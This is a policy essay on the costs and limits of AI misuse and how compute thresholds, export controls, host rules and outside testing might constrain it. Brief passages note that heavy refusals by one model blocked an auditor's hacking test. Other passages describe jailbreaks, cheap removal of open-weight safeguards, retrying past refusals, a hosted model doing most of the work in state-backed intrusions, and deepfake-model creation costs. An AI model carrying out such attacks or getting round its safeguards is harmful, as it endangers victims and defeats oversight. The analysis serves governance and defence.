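Getting past a closed model's safeguards mostly takes expert time. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) says that the time the institute's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The International AI Safety Report (2025) estimates that skilled attackers succeed about half the time if they get ten attempts.

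Several hours of an expert's time might cost about a thousand dollars, which a criminal group can afford. But a developer that notices the jailbreak can block it, close the account and keep the records, and then the attacker has to start again and pay again.

An attacker needs to pay only once to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The April 2026 safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, put the computing cost of doing so at under $500. Anyone who has done this can give the modified model away, so most later users pay nothing for it, and Moonshot can't restore the safeguards in those copies.

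Often the attacker doesn't even need to do that. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but refused none of ten tasks in which it worked as an agent to build attacks on software. The nonprofit SaferAI also found no refusals on hacking tasks, or on biology tasks that could serve good or bad ends, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. These results are compatible because a model that refuses an openly criminal request may help with the same technical work when nobody mentions a crime. DeepSeek V4-Pro did refuse some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by trying again.

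Strong refusals can also hinder auditors. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test on the model. Even an evaluator with plenty of money for tokens would have needed Anthropic to switch off the safeguards.

### Sexual images on home hardware

Abusers who make sexual images need much less from a model than hackers do. They don't need it to plan or carry out a long task without mistakes, and they can see at once whether an image is what they wanted. Image models are also far smaller than the leading language models.

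*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied customised image models shared on the websites Hugging Face and Civitai. It found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had labelled as showing a "celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted weren't famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 models of identifiable people that the study examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Many of the labels and descriptions indicated a sexual purpose, although both sites' rules restricted such uses.

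Making one of these models takes as few as 20 pictures of the person, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes. Renting the card for that long costs 13 cents at $0.53 an hour. Makers and online tutorials advertise these time and memory figures, and the researchers didn't build any models themselves, so a beginner may need several tries, but even twenty would cost less than $3. Someone who downloads a finished model skips this step.

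No limit on hardware could realistically stop this, because a rule that kept 24 GB cards away from abusers would also keep them away from millions of people who play games. The sites that share the models can do more. Only 2,804 accounts uploaded the Civitai models, and one user uploaded 975 of them, so banning a few people could have slowed the supply. Civitai seems to have enforced its ban on photorealistic models of children quite well, since Hawkins and colleagues found none. Their count leaves out models that people share privately, where a site's rules don't apply.

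The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The IWF thinks the release of several open-source video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. These counts depend partly on where the analysts look and what the public reports, so they don't measure how much of this material exists.

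The IWF's evidence suggests that a home graphics card is not always enough, and that skill and better equipment still matter for the most convincing material. Its analysts describe many images and videos made with powerful hardware and methods that can take months to learn. The IWF has also found companion chat sites that generate illegal images for their users, who need neither a graphics card nor any skill. People had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media.

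British law therefore targets the models and their makers. It is now a crime to adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model, and developing one carries up to five years in prison.

### Computing that someone else pays for

Some abusers don't pay for computing. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes a market in which criminals sell each other stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer to a model's host. The host then bills the key's owner for the criminals' use. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to access hosted models, including Claude, and estimated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

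A stolen cloud account that can rent GPUs is more useful to a thief than a stolen API key. The key gives the thief access to the hosted model with its filters and logs still in place. It hides who they are, and if the host closes the account, the victim loses access and the thief buys another key. With the cloud account, the thief can rent GPUs and run an open-weight model without any filter. Renting enough H100s to run GLM-5.2 would cost the victim more than $1,000 a day. A large company might take a while to notice the charges, but cloud companies often limit how many top-end chips an account can rent.

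People who run open models also sometimes leave the server open to the internet, which lets strangers send it requests. In January 2026, researchers from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 publicly reachable machines running Ollama, a popular program for local models. Most such machines probably hold small models, which would make them more useful for spam than for attacking a network. The owners pay for the electricity and may have no record of what the strangers asked.

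Theft of computing power weakens any rule that assumes dangerous users will be customers with large bills. When someone steals access to a cluster, a check on who rents it identifies the legitimate customer, and the prices in this section are an upper limit on what the abuser spends.

### Groups with money still use hosted models

Some states have used ordinary commercial AI services for misuse even though they can afford the machines to run private models, which suggests that hardware is not the main limit. In September 2025, hackers used Claude in about 30 attacks on companies and government organisations, according to Ferra.ru's *Хакеры снова использовали ИИ-модель Claude для атак на компании и правительства* (2025). Claude did 80% to 90% of the work automatically, and the hackers stole confidential data from four victims. Anthropic believes the Chinese state supported the hackers, but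 China denies involvement.

Influence campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026 also used a hosted model (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets.

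A hundred articles of 1,500 tokens each total 150,000 tokens, which cost $6 at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price. Even with many drafts, the operators would have spent very little on text. The Russian operators also had to pay for an office and staff, and the Iranian ones had to persuade editors that their journalists existed. A private model would have saved them almost nothing and would probably have been worse.

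These cases show that groups with money don't need private hardware, but they reveal little about how many use it anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic can report only what happens on their own services. A campaign that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines leaves no logs with either company, so most published cases will involve hosted services even if private misuse is common.

Such groups risk losing their accounts when they use a hosted model, and the developer can read what they wrote, warn the victims and publish the details. The attackers who used Claude may have accepted these risks because open models were further behind in 2025. Now that open models trail by 4 to 7 months, the next such group has less reason to do so.

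### Leaving hacking out of the training

A developer that can't supervise downloaded copies of its model can still decide what the model learns. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking material from the extra text that Kimi K3.1 Pro read midway through its training. It also removed tasks that involved looking for security flaws from the model's reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

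It then tested the model on finding and exploiting software flaws. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the removal scored 90.5%. The share of failures therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. That sounds like a lot, but an attacker who can retry would hardly notice. If every attempt had the same chance, the number of attempts per success would rise by a factor of

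0.905 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.12

or 12%. The removal does more good if the lost points are tasks that the model now fails every time, but the two scores alone can't settle which is the case.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is still much better at hacking than the model before it, which scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot's attempt to remove those skills reduced the gain from 57.5 points to 48. This isn't very surprising, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as understanding and fixing one, and Moonshot wanted the model to stay good at understanding and fixing programs.

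Restoring the missing knowledge takes suitable training material, people who know how to use it, and enough hardware to retrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Few criminals have all of these, though a state might. But the model keeps most of its hacking ability, so anyone who can run it may have little reason to retrain it. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that push hacking ability beyond the best that already exists. That still allows it to release a model almost as good at hacking as the best closed model, without that model's filters and account checks.

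### Which abusers each constraint stops

| Constraint | Whom it mostly stops | Who gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for the largest open models | Individuals who want to run them privately | Groups with a few thousand dollars, people with stolen cloud accounts |
| Filters and bans on hosted services | Casual users, and heavy users whom the host notices | Patient experts, buyers of stolen keys, anyone with a private copy |
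| Access only for vetted customers | Almost everyone else, including many defenders | Insiders, and thieves who get into a member's account |
| Hacking material left out of training | People who rely on the model for that knowledge | Attackers who can retry, or who can retrain the model |
| Sharing-site rules and criminal law | People looking for a ready-made abuse model | People who already have a copy or trade in private |
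| Skill | Beginners who attempt complicated attacks | Professionals, and users of apps that do all the work |

Misuse also requires skill, which price lists don't show. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that many of the AI-written attacks researchers had found in real use weren't very good. He thought criminals wanted to use AI to expand their work but mostly lacked the skill. Hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, so access to a model that would help was no longer what held them back.

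But skill is also the constraint that better models weaken most directly. When an agent does 80% to 90% of an attack, its operator needs to know less. By late 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra could break into AISI's hardest network on every attempt, and open models will presumably be able to do the same. Baker's observation is about criminals using last spring's models, and it may not hold for much longer.

The need for hardware mainly limits small groups and individuals who want to run the strongest open model, have no stolen account, and can't risk using a host that keeps logs. Even they can often wait, because a smaller model will probably offer the same ability within a year or so. People who make abusive images or bulk spam need too little hardware to be held back, and states can buy as much as they need.

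### How long defenders have to prepare

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, their developers can filter and monitor its use, and defenders with access can look for and fix the flaws it would find. That time runs out when an open model catches up, because anyone can then use the ability without safeguards.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, they should match those two between August and November. AISI warns that its results don't predict this, since the open models it tested had only caught up with closed models from before the jump. Still, the open model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in July, three months after Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten attempts.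 By that measure, the first open model caught up sooner than the 4-to-7-month lag would suggest, though it was less reliable.

A few months is short for many organisations. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI pointed out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. The hospital may also be unable to use much of that time, because it can't check its own systems with the closed model unless it is on the developer's list of trusted defenders. Otherwise, it has to wait for its software's developers to find and fix the flaws, or for the open model, which its attackers will get on the same day.

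Testers have even less time before a particular release. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. The British and American institutes published their first results on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. AISI planned to run its fuller tests after the release, when Moonshot could no longer take the weights back.

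## Rules that use computing power to find or limit dangerous models

Tests like AISI's can come too late, so some laws use the number of training operations to decide which models need scrutiny. A developer can estimate that number before training starts.

An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed would take about 9.4 million hours to do 10^25 operations. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 4,300 of them, which would cost $28 million to $42 million at late-2026 rates. Few organisations can spend that much on one model. Those that can have to get the chips from a few suppliers, and they track the hours they use because they pay for them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, adds that the largest data centres are impossible to hide because regulators can find them through power-grid monitoring and satellite images.

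Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, though the relationship is imprecise. Epoch AI's estimates of models' training compute from benchmark scores alone were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Rule | Training operations | What happens above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | In force |
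| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish safety information, report incidents and make no false statements about catastrophic risk; fines reach $1 million | Enacted in 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report the training run and its security measures to the government | October 2023 to January 2025 |
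| Proposed international agreement (Scher and colleagues, 2025) | 10^24, or 10^23 for retraining | Nobody may train the model | Proposal only |

Under the EU's law, a model above the computing threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who follow the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for these models, must write a plan for managing the risks and confirm it at least two weeks before release. They must also complete a full risk assessment before release.

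The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mostly to postpone duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendment, lists eleven changes and says nothing already in force was rolled back. The 10^25 compute threshold was already in force, and Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed it as in force in September.

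The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. MLex reported in August 2025 that France and Germany had asked for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although dozens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

### Kimi K3 and the two thresholds

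The usual estimate of training operations is six times the active parameters times the training tokens. Kimi K3's model card gives 104 billion active parameters, but Moonshot AI hasn't published the number of tokens. It hasn't published the GPU-hours either, which rules out the other method, and NVIDIA's version of the card lists the size of the training data as "Undisclosed". An outsider can only calculate how many tokens it would take to reach each threshold:

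10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot trained that earlier model on 15.5 trillion tokens. With the same number, Kimi K3 would have taken

6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

which is 3% below the EU's line and about a tenth of California's. The 3% means very little, because the token count comes from a different model.

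Kimi K3 probably crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with only 3 billion active parameters whose developers used 17.5 trillion tokens in the first training stage alone. Training Kimi K3 on that many tokens would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

Later training adds to the total computing power used. In *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, genaiassembling reports that Moonshot trained nine specialised "teacher" models and combined their skills in the final one. Other developers do count such stages. *Thomson* (2026), which describes further training of existing models, includes reinforcement learning in its total and even lists a 15-minute trial on eight chips.

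The first open-weight model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack probably falls under the European rules but not the Californian ones. To cross California's threshold, it would have needed about ten times as many training tokens as Kimi K2, or a very large amount of later training. A regulator would need Moonshot's records to confirm either point.

### The operations in one attack

The same arithmetic shows how little computing a single use of a model takes. An attempt at The Last Ones with the full 100 million tokens needs about

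2 × 104 billion × 100 million ≈ 2 × 10^19 operations

or roughly 480,000 times less than 10^25. The real number is probably lower, because a host doesn't fully reprocess cached text. If 95% of the tokens were cached, as in the earlier cost estimate, the new ones would take only about 10^18 operations.

At about $50 an attempt, 480,000 attempts would cost $24 million, close to the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations. A busy hosting company might do that much computing across all its customers, but no single attacker would use enough to stand out. A training threshold therefore applies to the company that makes a model and can't help anyone notice an attack.

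### Too many models above the line, and some dangerous ones below it

The EU's threshold was meant to cover only a few developers. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that the threshold might soon cover many models that were no longer among the most advanced.

Epoch AI's list, which stops around the middle of 2025, has 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that might be. The 33 came from twelve developers, so the number of companies was within the chairs' range at that time, though it may well not be now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028.

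Raising the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would only temporarily limit how many models it covers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These projections include only well-known models, and the 2027 figure ranges from 10 in Epoch's low scenario to 80 in its high one.

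Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would also exempt Kimi K3 from the rules, although it was the strongest open-weight model when it came out. The chairs proposed other remedies alongside a new threshold, including criteria based on what a model can do and a quick way for developers to contest the presumption. These would allow the Commission to exempt a harmless model without exempting every other model of the same size.

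Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let developers train a more capable model without crossing the compute threshold. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. If that's right, matching K3 with the older methods would have taken about 2.4 × 10^25 operations instead of 9.7 × 10^24. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that nobody worries about, while the most capable model below it keeps improving.

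Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, has a similar effect. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. An estimate of computing power based on Kimi K3's parameters and training tokens leaves out the operations Anthropic used to train Fable 5. It's unclear how much distillation helped. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi writes that it is clearly part of the explanation for the model's performance but nowhere near all of it, and that a model of this size should be good anyway.

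The last objection is that a model can do more when its user uses more computing power to run it. Ansari notes that none of the thresholds count this computing power. He suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but AISI's hacking tests with larger token budgets support the general point.

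For models above the threshold, the EU's rules partly account for the computing power available when people use the model. The safety chapter asks developers to consider it and lets them schedule extra tests based on it. Models below the threshold are exempt from this duty and the others.

### A first filter

People who defend thresholds mostly accept these objections. In 2024, Lennart Heim, who worked on the study by Erben and colleagues, and Leonie Koessler described a threshold as an "initial filter". It picks out models that deserve a closer look, and how strict the rules are should then depend on tests of what those models can do. Ansari also thinks thresholds are useful for this, provided that other rules cover what happens after training.

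Using computing power as a first filter works like the cascades that screen chatbot traffic, and it makes sense for the most expensive models. The developer knows early how much computing power a model uses, while a regulator that started with ability tests would need access to every model and money to test each one. If the filter selects a model unnecessarily, its developer has to do some extra paperwork and testing.

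Almost any language model that fits on one graphics card falls below the compute thresholds in these rules. A dense model the size of Gemma 4 31B would need 54 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The AliceAI model has 80 billion parameters in total, so it would fit on one 80 GB card with its weights stored at 4 bits each. Its four training stages combined took about 3.3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/30 of the EU's threshold and 1/300 of California's.

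Image models are smaller still. Epoch AI cites a reported figure of under 10^23 operations for Stable Diffusion 3 and found no image model above 10^25. The training threshold is therefore irrelevant to most people who make sexual images of others without consent. The July amendment adds two prohibited practices to the AI Act, one covering apps that make such images and the other covering AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. A ban on a particular use is harder to enforce against someone with a private copy of a model, but it applies to small models too.

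### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. These controls rest on the assumption that building a strong model takes many chips that only a few companies can make. They are meant to keep a developer from building such a model at all, whereas a training threshold adds duties for a developer who can already build one.

Kimi K3 is an awkward case for these rules. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* reports that Moonshot's disclosures point to Nvidia chips made to comply with the export rules, plus chips from another, unnamed company. Kratsios says Moonshot also obtained advanced chips directly and used clusters in Thailand. Tencent's technology news service guesses that Moonshot has several thousand chips of the H100's generation but doesn't have Nvidia's largest newer systems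 in bulk. That would be enough for a training run of 10^25 operations, which needs about 4,300 H100s for three months.

The shortage still seems to have hurt Moonshot, which had to pause new subscriptions after Kimi K3's launch because it lacked the computing power to serve them, according to genaiassembling. The shortage may also have pushed the company to find better methods. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that limited computing "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", Fortune (2026) reports. Moonshot might have made the same improvements anyway, since every developer wants cheaper training. Other developers can now read about many of those methods in its technical report.

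As of August 2026, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and other bills to tighten chip export controls and their enforcement were pending in Congress. If they became law and worked, Chinese developers might take longer to release strong open models, which would give defenders more time. Just Security's article supports this approach, arguing that it would also hold back China's military.

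Export controls do not restrict access to weights that are already public. A criminal in Europe or America can rent the chips for Kimi K3 from a local company, and a model that fits on one card runs on ordinary gaming hardware. The controls are based on the assumption that the danger comes from whoever trains the model. That is reasonable for a rival state, but a fraudster only needs a downloaded copy.

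### Customer checks by cloud companies

Some researchers want cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks must. Ansari describes Egan and Heim's proposal that the US government require these checks for customers who develop advanced AI. Heim and others later proposed that cloud companies keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. Ansari's survey presents these measures as proposals and lists no law that requires them.

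The checks would work best for training. A customer who needs thousands of chips for months signs a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, and the cloud company will want to know who is paying in any case. Running a model creates a much smaller bill:

| What the customer does | Hardware | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 10^25 operations | About 4,300 H100s for 90 days | $28 million to $42 million |
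| Runs ten attacks with Kimi K3 | 32 H100s for 10 hours | $960 to $1,440 |
| Runs Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits for a day | One 24 GB card | About $13, or only electricity for an owner |

A rule for customers who spend millions would miss the cases in the second and third rows. A rule for everyone who rents 32 chips would cover the second, but also universities, start-ups and hospitals analysing attacks on their own networks. The provider couldn't tell from the bill which customer was the attacker, and the rule wouldn't stop thieves using a stolen account.

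The international agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would set a much lower threshold, registering and monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Rahman reports. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips equal about 18 H100s, going by the peak speed in *Thomson*, so one new server with eight B200s would exceed the limit. An academic lab that bought one to audit Kimi K3 would have to register too. The agreement's supporters might accept that, because it is meant to stop anyone from training dangerous models. It would still not cover gaming cards.

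Checking what customers do with a hosted model is harder than checking who they are. Ansari points out that a training customer is large and easy to identify, while a host receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software. Reading those requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording who rented a cluster. A host that rents out bare chips doesn't normally see the requests.

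### Proposals on Chinese open-weight models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which has led some American officials and analysts to call for restrictions on them. Tests by CAISI, a US government body, give those calls some support. CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models by August 2026, according to Just Security, and one DeepSeek model it tested complied with every request for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

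The article proposes testing the models first, then writing standards, and only then restricting the models that fail. It rejects an immediate ban because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Commerce Department could act under an existing programme that covers foreign information technology, which it used in 2024 to prohibit products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and in 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in connected cars. It could bar American companies from hosting the AI models or from sending traffic to Chinese APIs.

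None of this was in force in August. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can publish standards but can't make them binding. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that distil American models. In July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter asking Congress not to restrict open models too early.

The policy analyst Dean Ball expects the government to discourage the use of Chinese models with something vaguer than a ban, The Decoder reports. He thinks it only needs to make companies nervous, for example by having the Federal Reserve warn that the models may have hidden flaws. Banks and other regulated companies would then avoid them. Ball thinks officials would try not to frighten the largest cloud companies, because start-ups might then move to less reputable hosts.

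All these measures would affect law-abiding organisations most. A ban on hosting would only hinder abusers who depend on American hosts. Abusers of Kimi K3 partly do, but those using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model can run it on a gaming card. A bank's security team would follow a warning that a criminal would ignore. Hugging Face's responders used GLM-5.2 after American services had blocked their work. Its developer, Z.ai, is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List under its former name, Zhipu. That listing restricts exports to the company and doesn't stop Americans from running its models, but a wider ban might.

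Some arguments for restrictions have little to do with hackers. The same article says that Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, even when they run on American machines. It also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious flaws when a prompt touched on topics the party considers sensitive. A rule on hosting or government purchasing could reduce these risks to honest users, but it would offer little protection against misuse.

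### Hosts as a point of control

Hosting companies might matter more as open models get larger, because fewer people will be able to run them on their own hardware. The workstation cards needed just to hold Kimi K3 cost about $272,000. Moonshot AI recommends serving it on 64 or more chips, which is far more than an abuser needs but shows that it expects companies with a lot of hardware to run the model. Hosts with their own API can log requests, add filters and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can.

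Companies that host models don't always filter or test them. Together offered Kimi K3 without Moonshot's filter. Microsoft said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, but its documentation now says that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves safety testing to the customer, according to Just Security. A government that wanted to use hosts as a checkpoint would have to require filters and logs, since hosts have little commercial reason to add them.

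Kimi K3's licence gives Moonshot some influence over the larger hosts. A company that sells access to models and has total revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use Kimi K3 commercially. Moonshot could use these agreements to demand filters or customer checks, but the licence doesn't specify the agreements' terms, and customers might never see them. The clause's obvious purpose is to get Moonshot a share of the money. It also exempts small hosts, which probably have the fewest people watching for abuse, and it won't deter criminals, who are willing to break a licence.

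Hosts are best placed to catch misuse when someone wants to retrain a very large model. The weights of Kimi K3 alone would take 5.6 TB at 16 bits. By Spheron's rule of thumb, full retraining takes four times the memory needed to run a model, or about 22 TB. That requires 280 H100s, which together cost $840 to $1,260 an hour, and engineers who can keep them all working together. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe how their company, Applied Compute, rebuilt parts of its software to do this and now sells it as a service. Customers of such a service send in their training tasks, so the host can check whether the tasks teach the model to do something harmful. However, removing safeguards costs much less than full retraining, at under $500 for Kimi K2.5.

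A group with enough money can also avoid hosts by buying its own server. Moonshot AI's page on Dell's model site lists a single Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible with Kimi K3.

Most abusers would rather rent chips than buy them, so the control depends on the least careful company in the market. If the large cloud companies checked everyone who rented 32 chips, an attacker who needs them for only ten hours could look for a smaller company that accepts prepaid credit and a made-up name. Rules in one country would push such customers to hosts in another, unless governments agreed on shared checks.

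Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and found that companies already run the basic technology for fifteen of them. But he concludes that this holds only when the host cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

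Rules for hosts could therefore stop many casual users of the largest open models, and some fairly capable users who can't afford a server. The rules would have to take effect quickly to be of much use, because within about a year people may be able to run equally good models on a gaming card, without a host.

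## Who supplies the computing for outside testing

Most closed models run only on machines that their developers own or rent, so a rule requiring outside testing works only if the testers get enough time on those machines. Two European texts address this directly, but most American and international ones name the testers and leave them with whatever computing the developer agrees to provide.

### The European code of practice

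Under Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer that signs the code agrees to give its testing teams "adequate compute budgets", which must allow for long runs, repeats and several runs at once. The teams also get engineering help, partly to fix bugs and refusals that would make a model look less capable than it is. Where appropriate, they can see the model's internal activity, and they get the version with the fewest safeguards.

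The developer must also appoint independent outside evaluators, with some exemptions, and give them adequate access, time and other resources on the same terms. It may not store or analyse their inputs to the model, or the model's responses, without their permission.

The code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests, which is about 28 calendar days. The 480 hacking attempts in the earlier example could use up to 24 billion tokens, so in that time they would need

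24 billion ÷ (28 × 24 × 60) ≈ 595,000 tokens a minute

That is less than a fifth of the rate needed to finish in five days, so a developer short of chips could offer a longer test instead of a higher cap.

The code sets no figure for an adequate budget. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* similarly criticizes the requirement for "appropriate" access because it doesn't define what that means in practice. But the code does require testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the abusers they are worried about, and a tester could use that standard to argue for a larger budget. If a criminal group could afford 50 million tokens per attempt, a test that stops at 2.5 million doesn't meet the standard.

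The code's glossary gives an idea of how much such a group might spend. It describes outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This definition covers people who break into organisations, and the code doesn't tie a testing budget to it. Even a tenth of that €1 million would pay for the larger hacking test, which costs at most $55,200.

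A developer can skip the outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on light benchmarks, and the developer must see no new way for it to cause large-scale harm. This saves money on minor updates, but a light benchmark can miss an ability that appears only with a large token budget.

The other exemption is for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. They must then account for the missing outside tests when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The European think tank interface recommended an exemption only after a search of the same length, four weeks. It argued that a firm requirement would encourage new evaluation organisations to enter the market. The exemption for similar models makes demand for their services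 less certain.

Small and medium-sized developers can ask for help from the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The code mentions "support or resources" but does not guarantee either. The AI Office is also drawing up independence and qualification requirements for outside evaluators, according to a Commission workshop notice.

The code is voluntary. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Neither Meta nor Moonshot AI is on the list. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

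Because the full assessment is tied to a model's release, the code probably wouldn't have required any outside test of the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

### When the Commission tests a model itself

Since 10 August 2026 the European Commission has had a more powerful option. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets it set minimum requirements for performance, response time and processing capacity when it demands access to a model for testing, whether it runs the tests itself or gives them to independent experts. To finish the 480 attempts in five days, it could presumably require a connection that handles 3.3 million tokens a minute.

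The Commission can demand the weights, the source code and access to the machines that host the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the model's state during use, and to have every level of access that employees have. The developer must not impose technical or other limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to turn off logging of the testers' activity. Because the developer must provide all this, it presumably pays for the machines too.

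This goes far beyond the API access that outside testers normally get. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had criticised the restriction to API access in its April comments on the draft regulation.

The regulation helps only the Commission and the experts it appoints. A university or newspaper still needs the developer's permission to test the same model. The Commission also has to make a formal decision about each model and find experts who can work with its weights. It can choose them from a standing list or from the AI Act's scientific panel, which should save some time.

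### American rules and proposals

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any, and a developer that uses none can say so. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

SB 53 provides for a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access for researchers. The plan depends on separate funding, and the law doesn't reserve any of the cluster for audits.

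In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that seeks voluntary government access to new models. The order doesn't require developers to get approval before a release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*. In September, the president and several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. The companies promise to have an outside auditor or evaluator check whether their safety controls work, and a committee of each company's board receives the results. But the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own tester and decide how much computing to provide.

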